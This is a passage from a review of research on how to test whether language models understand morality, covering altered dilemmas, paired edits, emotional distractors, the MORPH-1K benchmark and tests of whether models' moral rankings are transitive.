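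*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives instructions for writing such puzzles. The writer picks a puzzle that all the models have learned, makes the smallest edit that leaves a trivial solution, and checks whether large models still give the old answer, trying again if they don't. This method is good for finding failures but is a bad way to measure how common they are, because a model that fails one edited puzzle in ten would score zero on a set made up only of the puzzles it failed.

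*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a filter that may remove exactly the questions that confuse models, because annotators revised each riddle until the target models' answers settled on one clear interpretation. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) has a cleaner design. It pairs each of 30 famous riddles with a version in which changing a few words removes the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. People take the test too, which matters because they also answer without thinking.

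Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to moral cases in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*. For a later version of the study they ran each question ten times on seven models, according to the paper as quoted by Mind Matters (2025), and the models often gave the expected answer instead of adapting to the case. Mount Sinai, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, describes an example in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had already agreed, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

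Failures like this are evidence of imitation, but some happen because the model takes an unusual detail for a mistake. In one puzzle from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model noticed the condition, decided that it couldn't be meant literally and worked out the Fibonacci sequence anyway. A person who reads about a trolley heading for five dead people might also suspect a mistake. Testers can tell the model that the text is correct as written, or have it state the facts before it answers. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) describes a prompt that has the model state the facts first. Given a trolley heading away from five people, the model correctly listed among its deductions that they are safe. If a model answers well only with this help, it was reading carelessly without it, and we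 have learned little about its moral understanding.

Passing an altered dilemma is even weaker evidence. It takes little moral understanding to see that one shouldn't kill a person to save people who are already dead, so a pass mainly shows that the model read the question. Altered dilemmas also become well known. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, some with lobsters or sentient robots on the track. The problems are odd enough to seem new, but their wording matches a popular web game, so the models may have met them in training.

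### Proving novelty and marking the answers

Nobody can prove that a case has a new structure. A search can show that a text is absent from the training data, but two dilemmas with no words in common may have the same structure, and whether they do depends on how abstractly one describes them. The father's sperm donation is a lot like a father giving his son a kidney, which people have written about a great deal. In both cases a parent gives part of his body to help an adult child, and family pressure may make it hard to say no.

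Even evidence that seems to show recall of moral arguments can be ambiguous. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models the premises of well-known philosophical arguments and asked for the conclusions. Removing the source passage barely reduced the models' performance and often improved it; Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in every version of the task. The researchers conclude that the models knew these arguments from training. That is likely, but the models still had the premises, and a system that could reason could work out the conclusions from them.

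A partial reply is that a test doesn't need completely new dilemmas. Researchers can write dilemmas that differ from familiar ones to varying degrees and compare how quickly models' and people's answers get worse. If a model keeps up with people as the dilemmas become less familiar, recall becomes a less and less plausible explanation, but simulation remains just as plausible.

The other weakness is that a new case may have no agreed answer, which makes it unclear how to mark. But some new cases are easy, and thoughtful people will agree about the trolley and the corpses, or that the clinic is better than the deception. For hard cases, the tester can leave the verdict unmarked. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes scenarios in which an AI agent must act or wait under time pressure and either choice is defensible. It scores the model on whether it chooses consistently and coherently,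 not on what it chooses.

Testers can also mark whether the right considerations appear, as Chiu and colleagues did with their philosophers' criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) followed up by having models write the criteria themselves. The 89% agreement with the philosophers came from Claude Opus 4.6, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reached 86.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge, though a skeptic can reasonably conclude that an imitator could do the task. The gap between weak and strong models reappeared when they had to write an open-ended analysis, with Llama scoring 53.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 70.9%.

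One problem is that this kind of marking rewards long lists. Across 11 models, considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. Some of these extra considerations were probably good points that the philosophers had overlooked, but a model that mentions everything will also mention the right things. Markers should therefore deduct marks for considerations that don't apply. In the father's case, a model would gain credit for asking whether the couple felt pressured and lose it for warning about inbreeding.

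## Changing the details that matter and the details that do not

To deduct marks for considerations that don't apply, testers have to agree, case by case, on which ones do. Paired cases require less agreement. A tester writes a case, changes one detail and asks the model to judge both versions. The verdict should change if the detail is morally relevant and stay the same if it isn't. Two people who disagree about a dilemma can usually agree that the name of the street it happens on makes no difference.

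### Why a test needs both kinds of change

Suppose Tom opens a letter addressed to his flatmate Ana, who is in Portugal for a month and has asked him to open her post and tell her about anything urgent. A tester can move Ana to Peru, which doesn't matter. Or the tester can leave her in Portugal and have her ask Tom to keep her post unopened until she is back, which matters a lot. Three imaginary systems might respond like this:

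| Version | Approves of everything | Objects to opening other people's post | Tracks what Ana asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, "open my post" | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| Peru, "open my post" | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| Portugal, "keep it unopened" | Fine | Wrong | Wrong |

All three systems pass the invariance test, which checks that a verdict stays the same after a morally irrelevant change. Two of them pass because they never change their answer, and only the change to Ana's request reveals this. Testing only the relevant change isn't enough either. A system that changed its verdict whenever the text changed would respond to Ana's request, but it would also change its verdict for the Peru version. A system that guessed would get all three versions right one time in eight, so the tester needs several sets of versions.

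The two edits should also be about the same size. If the relevant edit rewrites half the story and the irrelevant one swaps a single word, a model that responds only to the amount of new text will seem to recognize which details matter.

A proponent predicts that a strong model will keep its verdict when Ana moves and change it when her request changes, with occasional slips like those people make. A skeptic who thinks models recall answers should expect them to miss the relevant change, because those answers fit the familiar version. A skeptic who thinks they rely on surface wording should expect them to change their verdicts when someone adds alarming words, but not when the relevant change is one inconspicuous word such as "unopened". A skeptic who thinks they simulate a thoughtful person should mostly expect success, since a thoughtful person would get Tom's case right.

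Researchers have done much more work on irrelevant changes than on relevant ones. Models missed a relevant change in the altered medical dilemmas, where they recommended overriding parents who had already agreed to a transfusion. *Some issues in predictive ethics modeling*, a short 2024 project by Fitzgerald, used contrast sets, which are small edits to existing test items, including some that change the correct answer. These edits substantially lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on a collection of moral stories, but those classifiers were older, narrower systems than today's chatbots.

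### Rewording a wrong until it sounds harmless

Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) provided the best-known early evidence of reliance on wording in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*. They had GPT-3 label one-sentence scenarios as wrong or not wrong. When the prompt included labelled examples that shared words with the scenario, the model scored 94.5%, compared with 93.7% for online workers. But its mistakes were unlike the workers', since in 59% of the cases it got wrong, nobody had disagreed with the official label. For instance, it labelled packing "clothes, gifts, and my dog into the suitcase" as not wrong.

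The researchers then reworded scenarios by hand to make GPT-3 give the wrong label. They changed "I robbed the old man" to an account of helping him take out his wallet and moving its contents to the speaker's hands, and GPT-3 no longer labeled it wrong. When they changed "I poured the hot coffee into the cup" to "I dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup", GPT-3 labeled it wrong. GPT-3 tended to label wrongs as acceptable when they were described in helpful-sounding language, and harmless acts as wrong when the words sounded dangerous.

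Albrecht and colleagues also checked whether rewording had preserved the moral content, a step that many later studies skip. Ten people judged each version and rated how far the rewording had changed the morally relevant details, from 1 (least) to 5. The median rating was 1 or 2 for 23 of the 30 published rewordings that changed GPT-3's answer. Some of the other seven were poor tests. "I adopted a cat from the animal shelter" became "I wanted the cat, so I took it from the animal shelter", which sounds like theft. Only 20% of people still thought it was not wrong, so it was reasonable for GPT-3's answer to change. In 14 of the 30 cases, rewording also reduced the share of people who agreed with the official label. The list contains only rewordings that worked, so it can't show how often rewording changes a verdict.

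These results are out of date. In a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues re-ran the reworded scenarios on GPT-4, which got most of them right. One scenario it failed was about moving a pen to a spot one inch to the right of the bridge of someone's nose. GPT-4 didn't realise that this is where the eye is. Only 60% of people had called that version wrong, so the mistake is weak evidence about GPT-4's grasp of morality. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had improved because it reasoned better or because of fine-tuning.

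### Labels and the order of options

Some models changed their verdicts after an even smaller edit. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) uses dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The researchers first repeated an earlier study with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, which had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

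The earlier study had also distributed the groups unevenly between the two options. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" whatever the cases contained would therefore seem to prefer saving larger groups over smaller ones, pets over humans, and men over women.

The researchers balanced the scenarios and gave them to four open models in 16 formats that varied details such as the labels, order and punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the scenarios. This is far better than guessing, which would do so for about one scenario in 33,000, but it is still poor. The researchers concluded that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas.

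Their own results support a narrower conclusion. They also looked at scenarios where the two groups differed in only one respect, and counted how often the answers differed across three formats. Random answers would differ 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers differed 16% of the time when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70% when it was between men and women. So its answers were fairly steady when there was a strong moral reason to choose one side, and close to random otherwise. A person who thought the sex of the victims was irrelevant, but had to pick a group anyway, might also let the order of the options decide. The models did well across formats when the choice was between killing people and sparing them.

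Testers can deal with much of the effect of order and format by presenting each choice in both orders and several formats, and not counting any verdict that changes with the format. Order can also disturb a ranking of wrongs, which requires many such choices to be consistent with one another.

### Emotional distractors

Some psychologists have reported that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes them less so. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in models. They collected 30 images and 30 short stories, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One pleasant story describes a picnic, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk man grabbing your sleeve at a railway station. They put a story before a moral question and joined the two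 with the word "Later".

One set of questions contained 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the action that follows a moral rule, as a share of the probability it gave to the two actions together. They averaged over both orders of the options, so a preference for "A" would not distort the result:

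| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues report that distractors can shift moral judgments by over 30%. That figure is for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and neutral stories also produced about two-thirds of the shift, so most of the effect came from adding any text at all. The judgments of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, shifted by about one point.

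The study also shows why invariance isn't enough. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, was steadier than any model in the table because it was guessing. It chose the moral action 48.6% of the time with no story and between 49.4% and 49.7% with one.

Unpleasant stories affected Qwen3 4B less when it reasoned before answering. On 50 of the easy choices, they lowered its score from 95.5% to 88.0% when it answered immediately, but only from 99.4% to 98.2% when it reasoned first. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context was less reliable. It removed most of the effect on Qwen3 4B but made Llama 3.2 3B slightly worse.

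In its written reasoning, Qwen3 4B sometimes treated the question as a prediction, considering that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and what someone in that mood would probably do. This is one of the few places where a simulator and a system that understands should behave differently. Shaw and colleagues point out that human writing often uses bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, so a system that predicts how a typical person would act should choose worse actions after an unpleasant story, while a system that responds to moral reasons should not. The results for Qwen3 4B therefore favour imitation.

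GPT-4.1's small shift is evidence that it isn't simulating a typical person. It could still be simulating a thoughtful one, who would help the hit-and-run victim even after a horrible afternoon. Nobody gave people the same stories and questions, so we also don't know how much someone who understands morality would shift.

### Burying the relevant facts

All these tests leave the moral facts easy to find. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov and colleagues examined what happens when those facts are harder to find. They divided moral competence into five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help. Six models wrote answers covering all five: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

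The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research. The researchers recruited 22 people without philosophical training to answer them too, and kept the best of the four to six human answers to each vignette. Then 590 raters read pairs of answers and said which was better on each skill. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into scores, with the lay answers fixed at 0. If a model scores β, the probability that a rater prefers its answer to the lay answer is

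e^β ÷ (1 + e^β)

so a score of 0.33 means that raters preferred the model about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any skill, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished vignettes that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Nine professional philosophers supplied answers alongside a new group of lay people, and 586 raters compared them. The models' advantage in spotting relevant features disappeared:

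| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |

A score of −0.35 means raters preferred Claude's answer to the lay answer about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at recognising missing information. A skeptic would predict roughly this pattern, since a model that has learned how people discuss moral features could talk well about them once someone has pointed them out.

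However, the two experiments were not a paired test. The second set of vignettes had more irrelevant detail, but it was also new to the models, used plainer language and told different stories. Different people wrote the human answers, and most raters were British, whereas most in the first experiment were North American. Any of these changes could have contributed to the reversal. The human standard was also demanding, because the models had to beat the best of several people.

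The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five skills. They may be no better at spotting what matters in an everyday story, or the lay raters may be unable to recognise a better moral analysis. If the raters cannot recognise one, the experiment could not have detected a model's superior understanding either.

### MORPH-1K

In 2026, Kilov and colleagues built a proper invariance test this time, using MORPH-1K, the benchmark of 1,000 generated vignettes. In one vignette, Anika Patel's family divides the care of its ageing relatives at a New Year ritual. She wants to pay an agency instead because she thinks the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work, but her father says it binds the family together.

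The test has five steps:

1. Each of eight models lists every morally relevant feature of the clean vignette. It does this three times, and the researchers merge the lists and remove duplicates.
2. The researchers add noise and repeat the request. The noise is one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories, or irrelevant details inside the vignette (a ticking clock, a spoon tapping a glass), or an unrelated chat between a user and an assistant.
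3. A fixed embedding model turns the features into vectors, which are lists of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this and equals 1 when the directions are identical.
4. For each feature in one list, the researchers find the most similar feature in the other list, then average these best matches. They do this in both directions, because a feature that appears only in the noisy list would not affect the score for the features in the clean list.
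5. To find out what a low score looks like, they compare each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated vignettes. The average is that model's floor.

The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Average similarity between clean and noisy lists ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the eight models, and every model scored at least about 0.16 above its floor under every kind of noise. But the noise significantly changed the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models were dividing the same content into more or fewer items, though they accept that the embedding might be too coarse to show a real moral shift.

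This method needs no human answers and no LLM judge. An LLM judge would make the test circular, because the judge would need the same sensitivity that the test is meant to measure. The calculation also always gives the same result for the same pair of lists.

### Why the two studies disagree about noise

Lazar, one of four researchers who worked on both studies, now writes that models "see right through the noise". He thinks that the 12 cases in the earlier experiments were too few, and that raters respond to irrelevant things like the length and style of an answer. He also says that models beat humans, including philosophers, at spotting relevant features in text. The published comparison doesn't support this for philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment. In that experiment, no model did significantly better than the lay people, who were level with the philosophers.

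Better models probably explain part of the change. MORPH-1K used models from 2026 and let them reason at length. Shaw and colleagues found the largest shifts in models with three or four billion parameters that had to answer with a single letter. Their results for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen3 4B with reasoning already suggested greater stability.

The two studies by Kilov and colleagues also measured different things, so both results could hold for the same model. In the earlier study, people compared a model's answers with a human's, whereas MORPH-1K marks a model down only if its answer differs from its own earlier one. A model that overlooked the pressure on the women in Anika's family both with and without the ticking clock could be rated below a careful human and still do well on MORPH-1K.

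A model may also list the same considerations every time but act on them differently. Shaw and colleagues tested their stories on 250 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Distractors changed some models' verdicts without significantly changing which moral values their explanations mentioned. MORPH-1K uses the same stories but collects only lists of features, so it would miss this kind of inconsistency.

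### How much a stable list tells us

Kilov and colleagues assume that the models do well on MORPH-1K's clean vignettes, based on earlier comparisons with humans that used other vignettes and older models. If the assumption is wrong, the benchmark rewards a model for making the same mistake twice. They acknowledge the related problem that a model could give generic answers. The floor catches the most extreme form of this, because a model that listed "honesty, fairness and harm" for every story would score as high on unrelated pairs as on matching ones. It doesn't catch a model that makes a specific mistake about each story and repeats it.

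The similarity score can also stay high when a model's feature lists differ in ways that matter. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean vignette, and its list for the noisy version has a close match for each, at 0.90, plus an eleventh feature about the ticking clock whose best match scores only 0.55. The average falls from 0.90 to about 0.87, still far above the floor. Embeddings also generally capture what a text is about better than who did what to whom. "Her father pressures Anika" and "Anika pressures her father" share almost every word and would probably get similar vectors, although they describe different wrongs.

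Some of the noise may also be morally relevant. The noisy version of the Patel story mentions that Anika is a nurse, which some people would consider relevant to who should look after the relatives. Two experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant, but they checked only 30 of the 1,000 vignettes.

A check on a much weaker model partly answers the worry that everything passes. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored much lower than the eight main models, and several of its scores were at or below 0.61, the average floor. So the measure can detect a collapse, but this doesn't show that it can detect subtler failures, because a model that small might be copying out parts of the noise or misunderstanding the request. Testing models of intermediate strength would show where the scores start to fall. Lazar himself says that moral sensitivity in written vignettes "basically seems solved" on this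 test, but that the test may not discriminate well enough.

The scores also lack a ceiling for comparison. Models answer somewhat differently when asked the same question twice, so it would help to know how similar two lists from the same clean vignette are. If that similarity is about 0.86, the noise had almost no effect on the best models, but if it is 0.95, the noise did change their answers and their score of 0.86 is less impressive.

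The biggest gap in MORPH-1K is that it never changes a detail that matters. Its floor compares each vignette with a completely different story, which is much easier to tell apart than the same story with one fact changed. Researchers could write a version in which the men in Anika's family do half the care and the women say they enjoy the ritual. A model that understands the case, or one that simulates a thoughtful person, should then drop the complaint about unfair pressure from its list. A model that relies on surface wording might keep it, because stories about women, ageing parents and tradition so often include it. If the similarity between the original and new lists were still about 0.85, as it is for a ticking clock, the fault could lie with the model or with the embedding. People would have to read the lists to find out which.

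## Whether a model's choices fit a ranking of wrongs

A model could list every relevant consideration in the Patel family's case and still weigh them inconsistently. Testers don't need to agree on the correct weights to check whether a model weighs considerations, because anyone who weighs wrongs against one another can rank them.

Take three acts: a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon, and a girl takes her father's car after her curfew. Suppose a judge gives each act a number for how wrong it is and, when asked which of two is worse, picks the higher number. If the judge calls the cat worse than the shortcut and the shortcut worse than the car, the judge must also call the cat worse than the car. This property is transitivity. Writing *x* ≽ *y* for "*x* is at least as wrong as *y*", judgments are transitive if, for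 any three acts,

*x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z* imply *x* ≽ *z*

If the judge can also compare every pair, allowing ties, there is a scale *u* on which *x* ≽ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). Suppose the judge calls the cat worse than the shortcut, the shortcut worse than the car, and the car worse than the cat. No three numbers can produce this cycle, so the answers didn't come from comparing fixed weights.

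Some philosophers doubt that "worse than" is always transitive. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses Larry Temkin's argument that common moral intuitions form cycles, so people must give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. The post replies that moral judgments are too noisy to reveal such fine detail. Temkin's best-known cases involve long series of small trade-offs between how bad a pain is and how long it lasts, so they give little reason to excuse a model whose choices form a cycle among cats, marathons and cars.

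### Seven wrongs, two at a time

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles in five models. They used one-sentence vignettes based on Moral Foundations Theory, whose categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They split care into physical and emotional, which made seven principles and 21 possible pairs. Each vignette described a violation of one principle, and the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which of two was morally worse. They used six groups of vignettes, from more to less severe, and showed every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model.

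Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first token (a word or piece of a word). Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". If "1" labels the cat and has a probability of 0.7, the model calls the cat worse with probability 0.7. A tester could estimate that number for a person only by asking the same question many times.

A chooser who sometimes picks differently can still be transitive, and decision theorists have several ways to define this. The researchers used three:

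| Standard | Assumption | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, applied with errors | In every pair, the act ranked as worse has a probability of at least 1/2 |
| High certainty | One ranking, applied firmly | The same, with a probability of at least 9/10 |
| Random utility | Several rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice | Some mixture of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities |

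To test random utility, a computer checks whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven acts gives the observed probabilities. A model can pass this test and still fail weak utility. Suppose the cat is chosen over the shortcut 60% of the time, the shortcut over the car 60% of the time, and the car over the cat 60% of the time. No single ranking puts the more often chosen act higher in all three pairs, but a mixture of rankings can give these probabilities.

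The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed:

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes are far more than guessing would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of presentation changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its choices. In one set, Grok ranked swerving to run over a squirrel as the worst act and a coach's wife holding a bake sale for a rival team as the least wrong. With the order reversed, it ranked cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman as the worst and eating pizza off a dead body as the least wrong.

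The 26 changed cases include both small and large changes. In GPT-5.2's ranking of the most severe vignettes, only two neighbouring acts swapped places, which matters little if they are about equally bad. Two of the four unchanged cases are not reassuring, because the same cycle appeared in both orders. Only GPT-5.2 gave the same complete ranking in both orders, and it did so at two of the six levels of severity.

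A model can also pass the weak utility test for a bad reason. At the fifth level of severity, Gemini's two rankings were nearly the reverse of each other, and so were Llama's. Each model must have favoured the same number in 20 of the 21 pairs, whichever act the number labelled. All four rankings were transitive and count among the 36 passes.

### How averaging creates a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models passed the tests for both weak and random utility. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's average passed the random utility test, although none of its 12 sets had.

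An invented example shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that the model calls the first act worse:

| | Cat over shortcut | Shortcut over car | Cat over car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the first set, the cat is worse than the shortcut, the shortcut is worse than the car, and the car is worse than the cat. The second set has the opposite cycle. The average still gives a consistent ranking of cat, shortcut, car.

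Neither set fits a mixture of rankings either. To fit the first set, a mixture would have to rank the cat above the shortcut in 90% of draws and the shortcut above the car in 90%. At least 80% of draws would then rank the cat above the car, but the cat beats the car only 40% of the time. The average of the two sets passes this test easily. Averaging can hide a failure of random utility but can't create one, because the average of sets that fit a mixture also fits a mixture. Averaging can hide or create a failure of weak utility.

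Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact and write that it matched none of the individual sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their full results show GPT-5.2's averaged ranking at its fourth level of severity, in both orders. Averaging can also reveal a weak but real preference that a strong pull towards one position hides. Testers could check for such a preference by seeing whether the average from half the sets predicts the model's choices in the other half.

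Even a real ranking might not be a ranking of moral principles. Human raters had judged the physical-harm vignette more severe than the disloyalty vignette at every level, so a model that responded only to severity would also rank harm above disloyalty.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, interpret cycles differently. They asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should kill, using characters from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on self-driving cars. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Statistical tests ruled out a single ranking with random noise for nearly every model and task, and cycles remained when they held the prompt and the order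 fixed.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which in most cases predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. They suggest that a model contains a "parliament of thoughts" because it learned from millions of writers with incompatible values. A skeptic can accept this idea, since a system that simulates a different sort of person each time it answers would behave the same way. A proponent can reply that a thoughtful person may also be torn between defensible rankings.

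In Wasson and colleagues' study, mixtures fit only 13 of 60 sets. The two findings are compatible because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still miss the exact probabilities. Chawla and colleagues also combined answers from four prompts and both orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit.

Some models also made intransitive choices when asked which of two cities had more people, a question with a true ranking. Some of the rankings inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices placed Denver third among 50 cities, and another placed it 41st. A cycle among a model's moral choices may therefore come from unreliability that isn't specific to morality.

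### Statements in seven graded steps

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this using statements from an earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which concluded that larger models have more coherent preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, and 100 of these ranked sets of seven passed the checks.

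In an invented example, a ladder runs from a malaria drug that barely eases the fever to one that cures every patient in a day. The researchers compared each step with 30 fixed statements, such as a museum reopening (also invented). For each pair, they asked the model 20 times which outcome it would prefer, swapping the order in half of the trials. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and fixed statement, one per step. If the drug beats the museum 50% of the time at step four and 45% at step five, the win rate has fallen and the curve fails the test.

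Each model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that never fall, so a higher score is better. A blog post by Lazar mistakenly describes it as the percentage that violate the order. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%. The highest score was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the further-trained version of GLM-4.5 scored 79.5% without reasoning. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They mostly chose step five over step four, yet sometimes picked step four over the museum more often than they picked step five over it.

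The score is hard to interpret because a flat curve passes, so a model that always chose the museum would get a perfect score. Only 58% of Opus 4.6's curves rose significantly, so at least 22% of them passed without a detectable rise. But a single small dip is enough to make a curve fail. In the main results, 87.4% of GLM-4.5 Base's curves had a significant upward trend, although an appendix describes its trend as going in the wrong direction. The gap between 10% and 80% may therefore be partly due to flatter curves rather than better-ordered preferences.

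The test also does a poor job of separating weak models from strong ones. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6%. It also isn't mainly a test of moral judgment, since 66 of the 100 ladders concern politics, the economy or personal finances.

### Lazar's hypothesis about unfamiliar statements

Lazar suspects that models become less coherent as statements get further from the data used to train their character. On this view, a base model is a mixture of billions of possible characters, and later training brings out one of them, the helpful assistant. The model may have coherent preferences about matters close to that training and revert to the mixture elsewhere. He had not yet tested this when he proposed it in July 2026.

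The evidence that prompted the hypothesis is thin. Models with reasoning averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom, and they also scored low on religion. There were four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and just one about religion. Ajayi and colleagues also offer the rival explanation that people disagree about religion and freedom, so the training text is inconsistent on those subjects.

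To separate the two explanations, researchers could use statements that are unfamiliar but uncontroversial, such as an invented disease becoming milder, and statements that are familiar but controversial. Lazar's hypothesis predicts less coherent choices on the unfamiliar statements, while the rival explanation predicts less coherent choices on the controversial ones. Researchers would have to decide how far each statement is from the training data before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure by calling the statement unfamiliar. If coherence didn't fall with distance among equally controversial statements, Lazar's hypothesis would be wrong.

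The claim that models fall back into the mixture could be false even if the other part of the hypothesis is true. It implies that the trained GLM-4.5 should choose more like GLM-4.5 Base on unfamiliar statements than on familiar ones. If both parts were true, they would be evidence against understanding, because a milder disease is better for the same reason whether or not anyone has written about it.

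### Four conditions on an agent's verdicts

The structural conditions in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* apply a similar idea to AI agents that make a single decision, so there is no ranking to check. There are four:

- Rewording the situation leaves the verdict the same.
- As the stakes rise, the verdict moves in one direction or stays put.
- In the same situation, the system nearly always decides the same way.
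- If everyone affected prefers an option and every authority permits it, the system chooses it.

The researchers tested nine models in three scenarios, about a chemical leak, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a question about a company's privacy policy. They tested every combination of five wordings and five levels of stakes 100 times. They also did extra runs in which one option was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale 96% of the time when the price increase was smallest and 2% when it was largest, which is a sensible response to the stakes.

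Most models did well on the second condition, and 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Rewording caused more trouble, and at one level of stakes it changed a model's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four condition scores, so a zero on any condition makes it zero. The models' averages across scenarios ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak scenario and 0.21 on the privacy scenario.

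High scores don't necessarily indicate moral competence. On the leak, several smaller models did well by deferring to the engineer however high the stakes were, which a simple rule could also do. The researchers also leave open what the low scores mean. A model might have a stable policy that wording disturbs, or it might have no policy beyond its responses to wording, which is a version of the imitation hypothesis. Their data fit both explanations.

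### People, and models that reason

People appear to do much better than models on transitivity, but the results aren't directly comparable. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested 28 people, and all of them satisfied weak utility and random utility, though a stricter limit on errors fitted poorly. Wasson and colleagues cite this study as an example of averaging, and four of their five models also passed after averaging. Researchers also have to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of choices, so they can miss small violations, whereas they can detect even tiny ones in a model's first-token probabilities.

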